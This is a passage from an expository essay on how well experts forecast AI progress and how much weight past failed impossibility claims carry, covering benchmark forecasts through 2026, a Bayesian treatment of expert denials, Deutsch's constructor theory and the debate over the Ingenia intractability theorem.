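Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one of which was to predict no change and the other to predict that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

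Always predicting "no change" works well for the same reason that Caplan did well. If five of a hundred proposed machines work, a person who rejects all hundred is right 95% of the time but wrong about the five that matter. Sceptics can therefore be right most of the time and still have made every famous failed prediction on the popular lists.

The organisers also compared people's accuracy in forecasting 2022 to 2025 with their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, and found almost no correlation. Recent accuracy is therefore little help in settling long-range disputes.

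### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better on AI when they looked only a year ahead and followed the subject closely. Epoch AI, a research group, checked 421 people's survey predictions of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents had found the survey through social media and a newsletter, and most had worked on or studied AI. Their expectations were high, with half predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

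The first column of figures shows the position when they made their forecasts, or just after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

| | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
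| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI counts four of the five benchmark forecasts as close. This is slightly generous for OSWorld, where Epoch's analysis first gave the result as 66% and later corrected it to 73%. The forecasters predicted too high a score on software faults. Their largest benchmark error was on computer security, where some of them had argued that companies would hesitate to publish high scores because a model that wins such competitions might also help attackers.

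Their revenue forecasts were much further off. The starting figure they had been given was partly out of date, but that explains only some of the error. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19 billion, which was still too low. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did, and they overestimated how much the public would worry. Here too, forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on short-range questions as those who expected them later.

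The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects new predictions every month from AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, it asked how well the best model would do in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14%, and did not expect 33% until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two, so the apparent five-year error came from a difference of about three problems.

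A later round had a similar result on a broader measure. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of a human expert's work. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within 18 days of the survey opening, the longest horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount the median expert expected by the end of the year.

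The panel also predicted when the horizon would reach eight hours. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may succeed less than 80% of the time, but the experts' date already looks too late.

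Panel members slightly raised their forecasts of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Both times, they rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 stands for a technology of the decade and 8 for one of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals stayed within a point of their first answer.

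One question came closer to whether something is possible at all. It concerned AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, most likely around 2050. The remaining 20% includes the chance that such AI is impossible, but also the chances that it arrives after 2100, that there is no demand for it at that price, and that the panel cannot agree.

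### The count that nobody has made

All these studies score forecasts that something will happen, or will reach a certain level by a certain date. No study seems to have taken a random sample of claims that a technology is impossible and followed them to see how many failed. The failure rate of such claims is therefore unknown. It could be 5% or 50%, and the evidence people usually offer would look much the same. No count supports either Clarke's law or the opposite view, that experts who call something impossible are nearly always right.

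The existing evidence does show that eminent experts have been wrong about what is possible often enough that their word alone does not settle a question. Numerical forecasts of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 were more often too low than too high, at least about what the models could do. The same was not true of forecasts about hydrogen or carbon capture, and the AI forecasts are not direct evidence about claims that have no date.

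A proper count would be tedious but not especially difficult. Researchers could take every issue of a few scientific and engineering magazines from, say, 1880 to 1950, record each statement that a technology could not be built, and then look up what became of it. They would have to separate strict claims of impossibility from weaker ones, and rate how obvious each claim had been at the time, so that a denial of perpetual motion counted for less than a denial of flight.

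Even a sample of 100 claims would be useful. If 10 of them had failed, the true failure rate would probably lie between about 5% and 18%, which would rule out both Clarke's law and complete trust in experts. The hardest part would be deciding what people had meant. In 1902, for example, Lord Kelvin told one American reporter that aeroplanes would never be practical, while another quoted him as having no doubt that somebody would invent a flying machine some day.

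## What past errors imply about a new claim of impossibility

Nobody has counted how often impossibility claims fail, but people still use the famous failures as an argument about new ones. In steps, it runs:

1. Eminent scientists dismissed flight and nuclear power, and engineers then achieved both.
2. Eminent scientists now call some new technology impossible.
3. Therefore they are probably wrong again.

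Careful writers usually stop short of the third step. They conclude only that the scientists might be wrong, which for some purposes is enough.

### Ord, Russell and Yudkowsky

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to human survival. In a passage that Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) quotes, Ord writes that people should doubt a technology when leading scientists dismiss it, but should not stake human lives on those scientists being right. His main example is Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Ord says Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction "the very next morning".

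Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the same story to show that a new idea may overturn an expert's denial within hours. He concludes that nobody can safely assume human-level AI is impossible or very far off. In his 2019 book, quoted in Human Journey's *Human Compatible*, he writes that betting against human ingenuity "is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake".

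Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction within a day or so of Rutherford dismissing atomic power, but he knew of no element that would sustain one, and the first reactor ran nine years later. The case shows how quickly someone can find the gap in an argument, not how quickly a technology arrives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites the story only as a reason to be uncertain about when advanced AI will come.

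Russell also criticised his own colleagues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). A report by AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, had said that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell objected that the report gave no argument, and asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This is a good question, because such a denial covers every possible design. But he also called the sentence the first public claim by serious AI researchers that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, which is too strong, since the report said "probably" and was talking about robots.

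Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is mostly about timing. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, apparently because nobody wanted to look frightened. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argues that no event will do the same for AI, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is close.

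Yudkowsky supports this with history. Wilbur Wright thought flight was fifty years away when it was two years away, and Fermi gave a chain reaction one chance in ten less than four years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they cannot see how to do something, and that they may be equally unable to see it whether success is fifty years away or two. He does not claim that "fifty years" always means two. Researchers also tend to judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have, and those tools can improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier.

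At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no program would score 80 or 90% on Levesque's trophy-and-suitcase test. That forecast probably held, but only by months. The two-year period had about a year left when Yudkowsky wrote about the exchange, and programs passed 90% in 2019.

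He also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some were asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a date 44 years away. Others were asked when there would be an even chance that all occupations were fully automatable, and they gave a date 121 years away. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions, because the second group had already given later and later dates for particular jobs. Even so, when the answer changes by 77 years with the wording, the dates are not very reliable.

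Aird agrees with most of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude but finds their cases less clear-cut than they suggest. Wilbur Wright made his forecast privately and recalled it seven years later, and he may only have been venting his frustration. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way round it, so Aird finds it less surprising that Szilard found one so soon. A reader of Aird's post replied that if denials provoke people into refuting them, experts are even less reliable guides. Aird's point helps explain the timing, but the reader is right that provoking Szilard did not make Rutherford's denial any truer.

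### A wonder long sought

In 1901, Newcomb wrote that if he called the airship impossible, people would cite philosophers who had called things impossible that were later done. He replied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference when the subject is "a wonder long sought and never found". LeConte had called the same appeal threadbare in 1888.

Both men were wrong about flight, but they were right that the steamship and the telegraph proved only that some surprising things can be done, not that any particular one can. In 1901 the argument from past successes supported the aeroplane, making rain with dynamite and squaring the circle equally well, and only the aeroplane worked. Someone who believed in flight for this reason alone was right by luck, but Chanute's figures for engines gave a reason to believe in it that did not apply equally to making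 rain with dynamite.

Newcomb then replaced it with his own generalisation, that inventors do not solve the obvious, long-studied problems and progress comes where nobody expects it. He said an imaginative person in 1801 would have predicted flying machines but not steamships, railways, telegraphs or telephones. The steamship is a poor example, because John Fitch had run a passenger steamboat on the Delaware in 1790. The generalisation also fails. Calude and Svozil (2009), in *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?*, point out that alchemists dreamed of making gold from other elements such as mercury, and that nuclear reactions now do it. Furnaces and acids could not have done it, and the alchemists' long failure was good evidence of that, but it was poor evidence that the goal was impossible.

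The astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar point about ridicule in *Broca's Brain*. He wrote that people laughed at Columbus, the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the clown" (Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes*). Bozo was a children's entertainer on American television. Quotewise includes the sentence before the quotation, which shows that Sagan was answering people who defend fringe beliefs by pointing to ridiculed geniuses of the past.

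People who dismiss a new claim of impossibility because experts have wrongly rejected inventions before confuse the share of great inventions that experts rejected with the share of rejected inventions that were great. Experts could have rejected most great inventions even if nearly everything they rejected was worthless. Similarly, even if people had laughed at every genius, very few of those they laughed at might have been geniuses.

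### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, connects the two proportions. Let F mean that a technology is feasible and D that experts deny it. Then

P(F | D) / P(not F | D) = P(F) / P(not F) × P(D | F) / P(D | not F).

The left side is the odds that the technology is feasible, given that experts have called it impossible. It equals the odds before they said so, multiplied by how often experts call feasible technologies impossible and divided by how often they call infeasible ones impossible.

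All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose inventors propose 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are feasible. Experts deny 90% of the infeasible ones, which is 810, and 20% of the feasible ones, which is 20. The odds of feasibility start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, and the denial changes them to

1/9 × 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.025,

which is a probability of 2.4%. This is the same as the 20 feasible technologies among the 830 that the experts denied. The experts' word has cut the chance from 10% to 2.4%, although they have also made 20 embarrassing mistakes, enough to fill a popular book.

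Much worse experts would still give some information. If they denied 80% of the feasible technologies and 90% of the infeasible ones, their denial would lower the chance that a technology is feasible from 10% to 9%. It could raise the chance only if they denied feasible things more often than infeasible ones. Suppose that "very probably wrong" in Clarke's first law means wrong nine times in ten, and that a third of all proposals are feasible. For the law to hold, experts would have to be 18 times as likely to deny a feasible technology as an infeasible one. They might be a little more likely to deny feasible ones, if they bother to deny only things that someone is about to try, but hardly 18 times as likely.

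Ord's advice holds even if the experts are probably right. A precaution that costs $1 million and is sure to prevent a loss of $1 billion is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%, so a 2.4% chance easily justifies it. An investor hoping to profit from the same technology could reasonably decline to invest at those odds. But the same reasoning can be applied to any alarming scenario once someone assigns it a probability. Russell has accepted that a warning needs a convincing argument that the chance is more than infinitesimal, and past mistakes about other technologies do not provide that argument.

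### Which inventions to count

The 10% in the example came from counting every proposal, including perpetual motion machines. Suppose that 700 of the 900 infeasible proposals break a well-tested law of physics, and that experts deny that any of those 700 are feasible. The other 300 of the 1,000 proposals break no known law, and they include all 100 feasible ones.

| | All proposals | Break a known law | Break no known law |
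|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Infeasible | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| Feasible but denied by experts | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Infeasible and denied by experts | 810 | 700 | 110 |
| Share of denied proposals that are feasible | 2.4% | 0% | 15.4% |

When the same experts, with the same record, call a proposal in the smaller group impossible, the chance that it is feasible is 15.4% instead of 2.4%. This is partly because a third of the proposals in this group are feasible, a larger share than before. The experts are also worse at telling feasible proposals from infeasible ones here, since they call 55% of the infeasible proposals and 20% of the feasible ones impossible. Much of their overall accuracy came from rejecting perpetual motion machines, which takes little skill.

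If nature already does what the inventors want to do, the initial probability that the technology is possible may be even higher. Someone who starts at 95%, and thinks the experts are no better at telling possible technologies from impossible ones than in the last column, ends at 87% after the experts say it is impossible.

It makes sense to compare a new case with the narrowest group of past cases that there is reason to put it in. If a proposal breaks no known law, the failures of perpetual motion are little evidence against it. But people often disagree about whether a proposal breaks a known law. Newcomb would have said that a man-carrying aeroplane broke a law about weight and size, at least with the metals of his day. A reader had to examine his argument to decide which column of the table the aeroplane belonged in, and could then judge his claim without the table.

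Other groupings are misleading because people choose them with the outcome in mind. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Aird, argued that even hand-picked cases count if they come from a small enough set. If nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are among the 100 most important technologies, then at least 2% of important technologies surprised almost the whole world. Among technologies that do arrive, 2% is a reasonable minimum for the share that come as a surprise. It does not help estimate whether a new technology will arrive, because every technology in the set did.

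Ord and Yudkowsky's four cases, like the popular lists of failures, are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. As Aird notes, people looking for experts' mistakes could have found four almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

Optimists have also made failed predictions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists technologies that experts confidently called imminent, including commercial hydrogen cars, drone delivery, anti-ageing therapies and Moon bases. It compares technological development to crossing a foggy forest, where travellers cannot see all the paths or all the boulders blocking them. The comparison is apt, but it is hard to reconcile with the forecast in the title, since a chance below 1% leaves very little room for unseen paths. AI experts are deeply divided, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) observes, and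 judging their claims by past errors requires counting the mistakes of both sceptics and enthusiasts.

### Whatever the laws of physics allow

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, offers a reason for optimism that does not depend on counting cases. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he argues that with the right knowledge, people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, as accurately as they like short of perfection. His argument runs as follows:

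1. Suppose that no law of nature forbids a task, but nobody ever performs it beyond a certain accuracy.
2. This may be an accident, in which case the task is still possible.
3. There may be an obstacle that comes from a lack of knowledge or wealth. Deutsch calls such obstacles parochial, and they do not make the task impossible either.
4. The only other kind of obstacle is one that must remain whatever anyone learns. A true statement that such an obstacle exists would itself be a law of nature.
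5. That law would forbid the task, which contradicts the first step. So no such obstacle exists.

The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the fourth step, which counts every permanent obstacle as a law. This makes the conclusion close to a definition. It rules out a barrier that stops people for ever without being part of how the world works, and some claims about what machines can never do seem to rely on such a barrier. But it cannot show that any particular machine is possible, because that would require knowing that no law forbids it.

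People do not know all the laws. When 's Gravesande examined Orffyreus's wheel in 1721, physicists had not yet established the conservation of energy, so a capable scientist could believe that nothing forbade perpetual motion. It was already impossible by Deutsch's definition, but 's Gravesande could not have learned this from the definition. Known laws can also have consequences that nobody has worked out, as the law of electric force did before Earnshaw proved his theorem. Finding no known law that a technology breaks is therefore not enough to apply Deutsch's thesis, which requires that it break no law at all.

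Cost is another difficulty. Physicists can make gold from mercury, but so far it has cost far more than mined gold. Deutsch would say that lack of wealth is parochial, and he would be right in his sense of "possible", but for a jeweller the result is the same as if it could not be done. Hossenfelder has a separate category for goals that are possible in theory but impossible in practice, and the Jupiter-sized graviton detector belongs there.

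Time may also run out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a calculation by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman of how much computing any civilisation could ever do in an expanding universe. It allows about 600 years of Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. At one doubling every two years, that is 300 doublings, so computers would become

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

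times as powerful. This sounds like enough for anything. But a search through every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, so all that growth would let people add only 300 choices to the longest search they can manage today. Deutsch can accept this limit, since it follows from the laws of physics. People who use his thesis to dismiss objections about resources have to check first that the resources exist.

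The thesis also does not settle whether anyone will ever acquire the right knowledge. Hossenfelder warns that people naturally overestimate how well they can understand and control the world, and that the human brain may set its own limits, though she leaves open whether people could enhance it. Deutsch's second step allows that a possible task may never be carried out, so he is not predicting, as Clarke did, that people will eventually achieve everything possible.

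Calude and Svozil go further than Deutsch and claim that fundamental limits come only from our limited imagination. Besides gold, they cite antibiotics, which cure infections such as plague that doctors considered untreatable a hundred years ago. These examples repeat the argument from history and include only successes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and Calude and Svozil argue that quantum physics can get past this limit. A quantum device that produces truly random digits may well generate a sequence that no program could. But nobody can use it to determine reliably whether a particular program stops, so it does not do what Turing proved impossible.

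### Examining the argument, then the date

A reader can learn more from an expert's reasons than from the expert's reputation. Newcomb's calculation compared two machines of the same design, and its result would have been the same whether or not some other design could fly. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was therefore 1, and his denial should not have changed the mind of anyone who noticed that he had assumed a single design. Desaguliers's argument against perpetual motion was stronger evidence, because it would have failed if any arrangement of weights could gain energy from a full turn.

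Finding a hidden premise in an argument for impossibility removes a reason for doubt but doesn't provide evidence that the technology will work. A reader who spotted the flaw in Newcomb's argument still needed evidence for flight, such as Langley's models or Chanute's engines. When experts give no reasons, as Russell complained of the AI100 report, readers have no premise to examine and must rely on the experts' track record.

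When a technology will arrive is a separate question from whether it is possible, and needs different evidence. Simon, for example, wrongly forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Yudkowsky argues that to know human-level AI is decades away, we would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find. By the same reasoning, we can't know that it is close without knowing that few pieces are missing.

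A distant date also doesn't justify inaction the way impossibility would. Nobody has to prepare for something that can never happen, but the right time to start preparing for something far off depends on how long the preparations take. In Russell's example, astronomers expect an asteroid to hit the Earth in 2069, and nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on the problem.

Keeping the two questions apart also shows how much a missed deadline should count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone thinks a technology is 90% likely to be feasible and that, if it is, engineers have a 20% chance of building it in any given decade. The chance that they build it in the first decade is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. If they fail, the chance that it is feasible becomes

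(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 88%.

One missed deadline lowers the probability that machines will ever do the work by only two percentage points, and after five failed decades it is still about 75%. People who laughed at Simon's forecast in 1985 were right about his date but had learned little about whether machines would eventually do the work.

A long, failed search is evidence that a goal is impossible, as Newcomb believed, but only to the extent that the searchers had a real chance of reaching it. Inventors without a light engine had almost no chance of achieving powered flight, even though it was possible, so their centuries of failure were almost no evidence against it.

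## Arguments that science cannot be fully automated

People who say that machines can never do all of science usually give reasons, which readers can check without knowing how often earlier sceptics were wrong. These reasons come from the philosophy of science, computer science, studies of how people reason, and sociologists' observations of scientists at work.

### No rules for having ideas

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that there is no logical method for having new ideas. He left it to psychologists to explain how a theory occurs to someone, and thought that logic mattered only when scientists tested the theory. Carl Hempel, another philosopher, gave a more detailed argument in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966):

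1. Theories use concepts that do not appear in descriptions of the data. A record of the volumes of gases that react together, for example, does not mention atoms.
2. A mechanical rule that led from data to theories would therefore have to supply new concepts.
3. No general mechanical rule can do that.
4. So scientists have to invent their theories and cannot derive them from the data.

Hempel allowed for simple exceptions. If someone has measured the length of a copper rod at several temperatures, a curve-fitting rule will turn the measurements into a formula. But somebody must first decide that temperature is what matters.

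Popper and Hempel were mainly attacking the idea that scientists reason straight from observations to laws. A sceptic who uses their point against automation must also assume that a machine can make discoveries only by following a rule that is sure to work. Herbert Simon, whose forecasts of when machines would master chess and human work were too early, rejected that assumption in a 1973 article, *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* He argued that discovery is a search, and that one search method can be much better than another even if neither is certain to succeed.

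One of Simon's examples was a string of letters like ABMCDMEFMGHM. A program can find the pattern without trying every possible description. By testing a few simple relations, such as "same letter" and "next letter in the alphabet", it soon finds that every third letter is M while the others run in alphabetical order. This does not establish that the pattern will continue, but human scientists cannot be certain of that either.

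In an earlier paper Simon had shown how much a little guidance can help. Imagine a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need, on average, about half of them:

½ × 100¹⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts.

If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 10 × 50 = 500 attempts. The burglar cannot deduce the combination in either case, but the clicks show when part of it is right. Scientists often get similar clues, for example when a formula fits most of the data. But sometimes a partly correct theory fits the data no better than a wrong one, and then the search is slow for both people and machines.

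Simon's answer is weaker against Hempel's point about new concepts, because early discovery programs such as BACON searched among concepts their programmers had chosen. However, a program can define new quantities from old ones, just as physicists define density as mass divided by volume. A system that can write any computer program can also express any theory precise enough to calculate with. The enormous number of possible theories makes the search difficult but not impossible.

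Popper's account even suits machines quite well, because it allows a theory to come from any source. Hempel mentioned the chemist August Kekulé, who said that he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed off and saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained their results, and they could have tested it equally well if a machine had proposed it.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, revives this argument and applies it to large language models (LLMs). It distinguishes abduction, which invents a cause to explain a surprising result, from deduction, which draws out what follows from a rule, and induction, which finds patterns in data. According to the paper, Einstein used abduction when he imagined physical situations before anyone had written down the axioms he needed. The paper calls language models "structurally incapable"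 of abduction. But The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that Zahavy also proposes a remedy. A system could experiment inside a simulated world, where it might cut the cable of a lift and see what happens.

Zahavy's argument therefore concerns one kind of machine. He may also underrate that kind, since finding a proof takes guesses about which intermediate statements will help, as well as deduction. To prove the local smoothing conjecture, OpenAI's model invented a new auxiliary equation, though not a new theory of nature.

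Popper and Hempel were right that no rule guarantees discovery. This limit applies to every scientist as well as every possible machine, so it does not identify anything that only people can do.

### The Ingenia theorem

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her colleagues tried to prove mathematically that engineers cannot produce human-like AI by machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that producing human-like AI this way would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

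One thought experiment involves an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. She only has to find a program that behaves like a person slightly more often than would happen by chance.

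In the formal version, a situation is a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that people might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the chance level, so if people might do two of eight possible things, a random choice is right 25% of the time. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it cannot shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Dr Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n), which can be equally small.

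Van Rooij and colleagues claim that this task is NP-hard. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a fast method can solve it, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. If n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes, for which a proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

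Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. OpenAI's system disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, but this did not settle the question, because that hypothesis is a stronger claim.

The proof relies on an earlier result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. In the problem he studied, someone receives strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to work out which. The proof of the Ingenia theorem then goes as follows:

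1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method.
2. Give it Hirahara's examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If a perfect short program exists, the method will sometimes produce one that clearly beats chance. If none exists, it never will.
5. The test therefore solves Hirahara's problem quickly, which should be impossible. So Dr Ingenia has no fast method.

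Even a weak method would be enough for this test. Suppose each attempt has only a 1% chance of producing a program that is right 51% of the time. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. On a million fresh examples, a successful program gets about 510,000 right, while guessing gets 500,000, give or take about a thousand.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly. They add that nobody can automate the creation or explanation of minds. Van Rooij and Guest go further in their preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the Sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI.

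### Which data the proof covers

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in the proof, which he describes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Dr Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof later gives it Hirahara's strings instead, which may follow any pattern. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those strings. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

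To apply this to human behaviour, van Rooij and colleagues have to assume that such behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest patterns. They do not prove this, and it is unlikely, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out something machines already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which machines have recognised well since 2012. If one replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", every step works as before, and the conclusion is that machines cannot learn to recognise the photographs.

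A better proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to account for how engineers design learning systems to suit particular kinds of data, as they have for images. A defender might reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy answers that some such tests would be unfair. For example, neither a machine nor another person can predict a message encrypted with a secret key they have never seen.

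He claims only that nobody has proved human-level AI infeasible, not that it is feasible. His objection defeats the proof as it stands, and van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem in their preprint without answering the objection.

Children are also evidence against the conclusion, since they learn to behave like people from far fewer examples than Dr Ingenia has. They start with brains shaped by evolution, but evolution took about four billion years on one planet, well short of the resources supposedly required under the theorem.

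Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems do not beat chance even by a small margin. This is hard to believe of language models, which predict the next word of human text correctly far more often than random guessing would. A defender could say that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow more complex without limit, so success at one level of complexity does not refute it. But on that reading, the theorem does not show that machines will fail at the level of complexity scientists deal with.

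Automating science also does not require a machine that behaves like a person. AlphaGo Zero learned to beat the best Go players without studying any human games, and a machine's theories could likewise be correct even if it found them in a way no person would.

Another set of proofs is directly about finding theories. Patricia Rich and colleagues published them in 2021, and *Intractability in cognitive science* (2025), a blog post, summarises them. In the proofs, a character called Dr Conjectura knows something about how a cognitive system works and how it behaves, and must find an explanation that fits. If explanations can be any length, no program can solve this problem in general. If their length is limited, the problem is NP-hard, even when the system itself is easy to run.

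Van Rooij and Guest conclude from this that cognitive science "cannot be automated". But they also think that scientists' own reasoning is a form of computation with the same limits, so if the proofs rule out machine theorists, they rule out human ones too. Van Rooij and Guest accept that people have no efficient and reliable method for finding theories. They say all anyone can do is propose theories, many of them badly wrong, and analyse them carefully. They give no reason why a machine could not work the same way.

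NP-hard problems can also be manageable in practice. Finding the shortest route through a long list of addresses is NP-hard, but delivery companies still plan good routes, because they don't need the shortest one and real lists of addresses aren't the hardest possible cases. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from computational complexity leave out extra computing resources and how much a small advantage in intelligence can be worth.

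Guest also has practical worries. She told Radboud University that researchers who hand their work to AI may get stuck in existing theories, and that future scientists may lose their skills. Both could happen even if machines were able to do the work.

### Beliefs that go beyond the data

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study business strategy and management, make an argument based on how people come up with new ideas. In outline, Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that:

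1. AI systems base their beliefs on patterns in past data.
2. Discoveries often begin with a belief that the existing data do not support.
3. People can hold such a belief because they have a theory about causes, and they do experiments to get the data that might support it.
4. So AI can imitate what people already know but cannot produce genuinely new knowledge.

One of their examples is Galileo. A language model trained in 1633 would have denied that the Earth moves, because most of its training texts denied it. Their longest example is heavier-than-air flight. By the same reasoning, a model trained on the magazines of 1888 would have agreed with LeConte.

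They also compare how machines and children learn language. The models of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person reading 150 words a minute, day and night, would need about 164,000 years to read that much. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, about 350,000 times less. People need far less text to learn a language, but the comparison does not measure what a machine can discover after it has learned one.

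The history of flight supports the argument less than it seems to. LeConte corrected his mistake when he read Langley's measurements. Chanute's figures already made flight look feasible, so the Wrights disagreed more with most people's opinion of the evidence than with the evidence itself. A machine could have been right about flight if it had compared the weight of engines with the power a wing needs, although one that merely repeated the majority view would have been wrong.

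A researcher also does not have to believe an idea to test it. A cheap experiment can be worth running even if it has only a small chance of leading to a very valuable discovery. A program whose beliefs match the data perfectly could also decide to run such an experiment.

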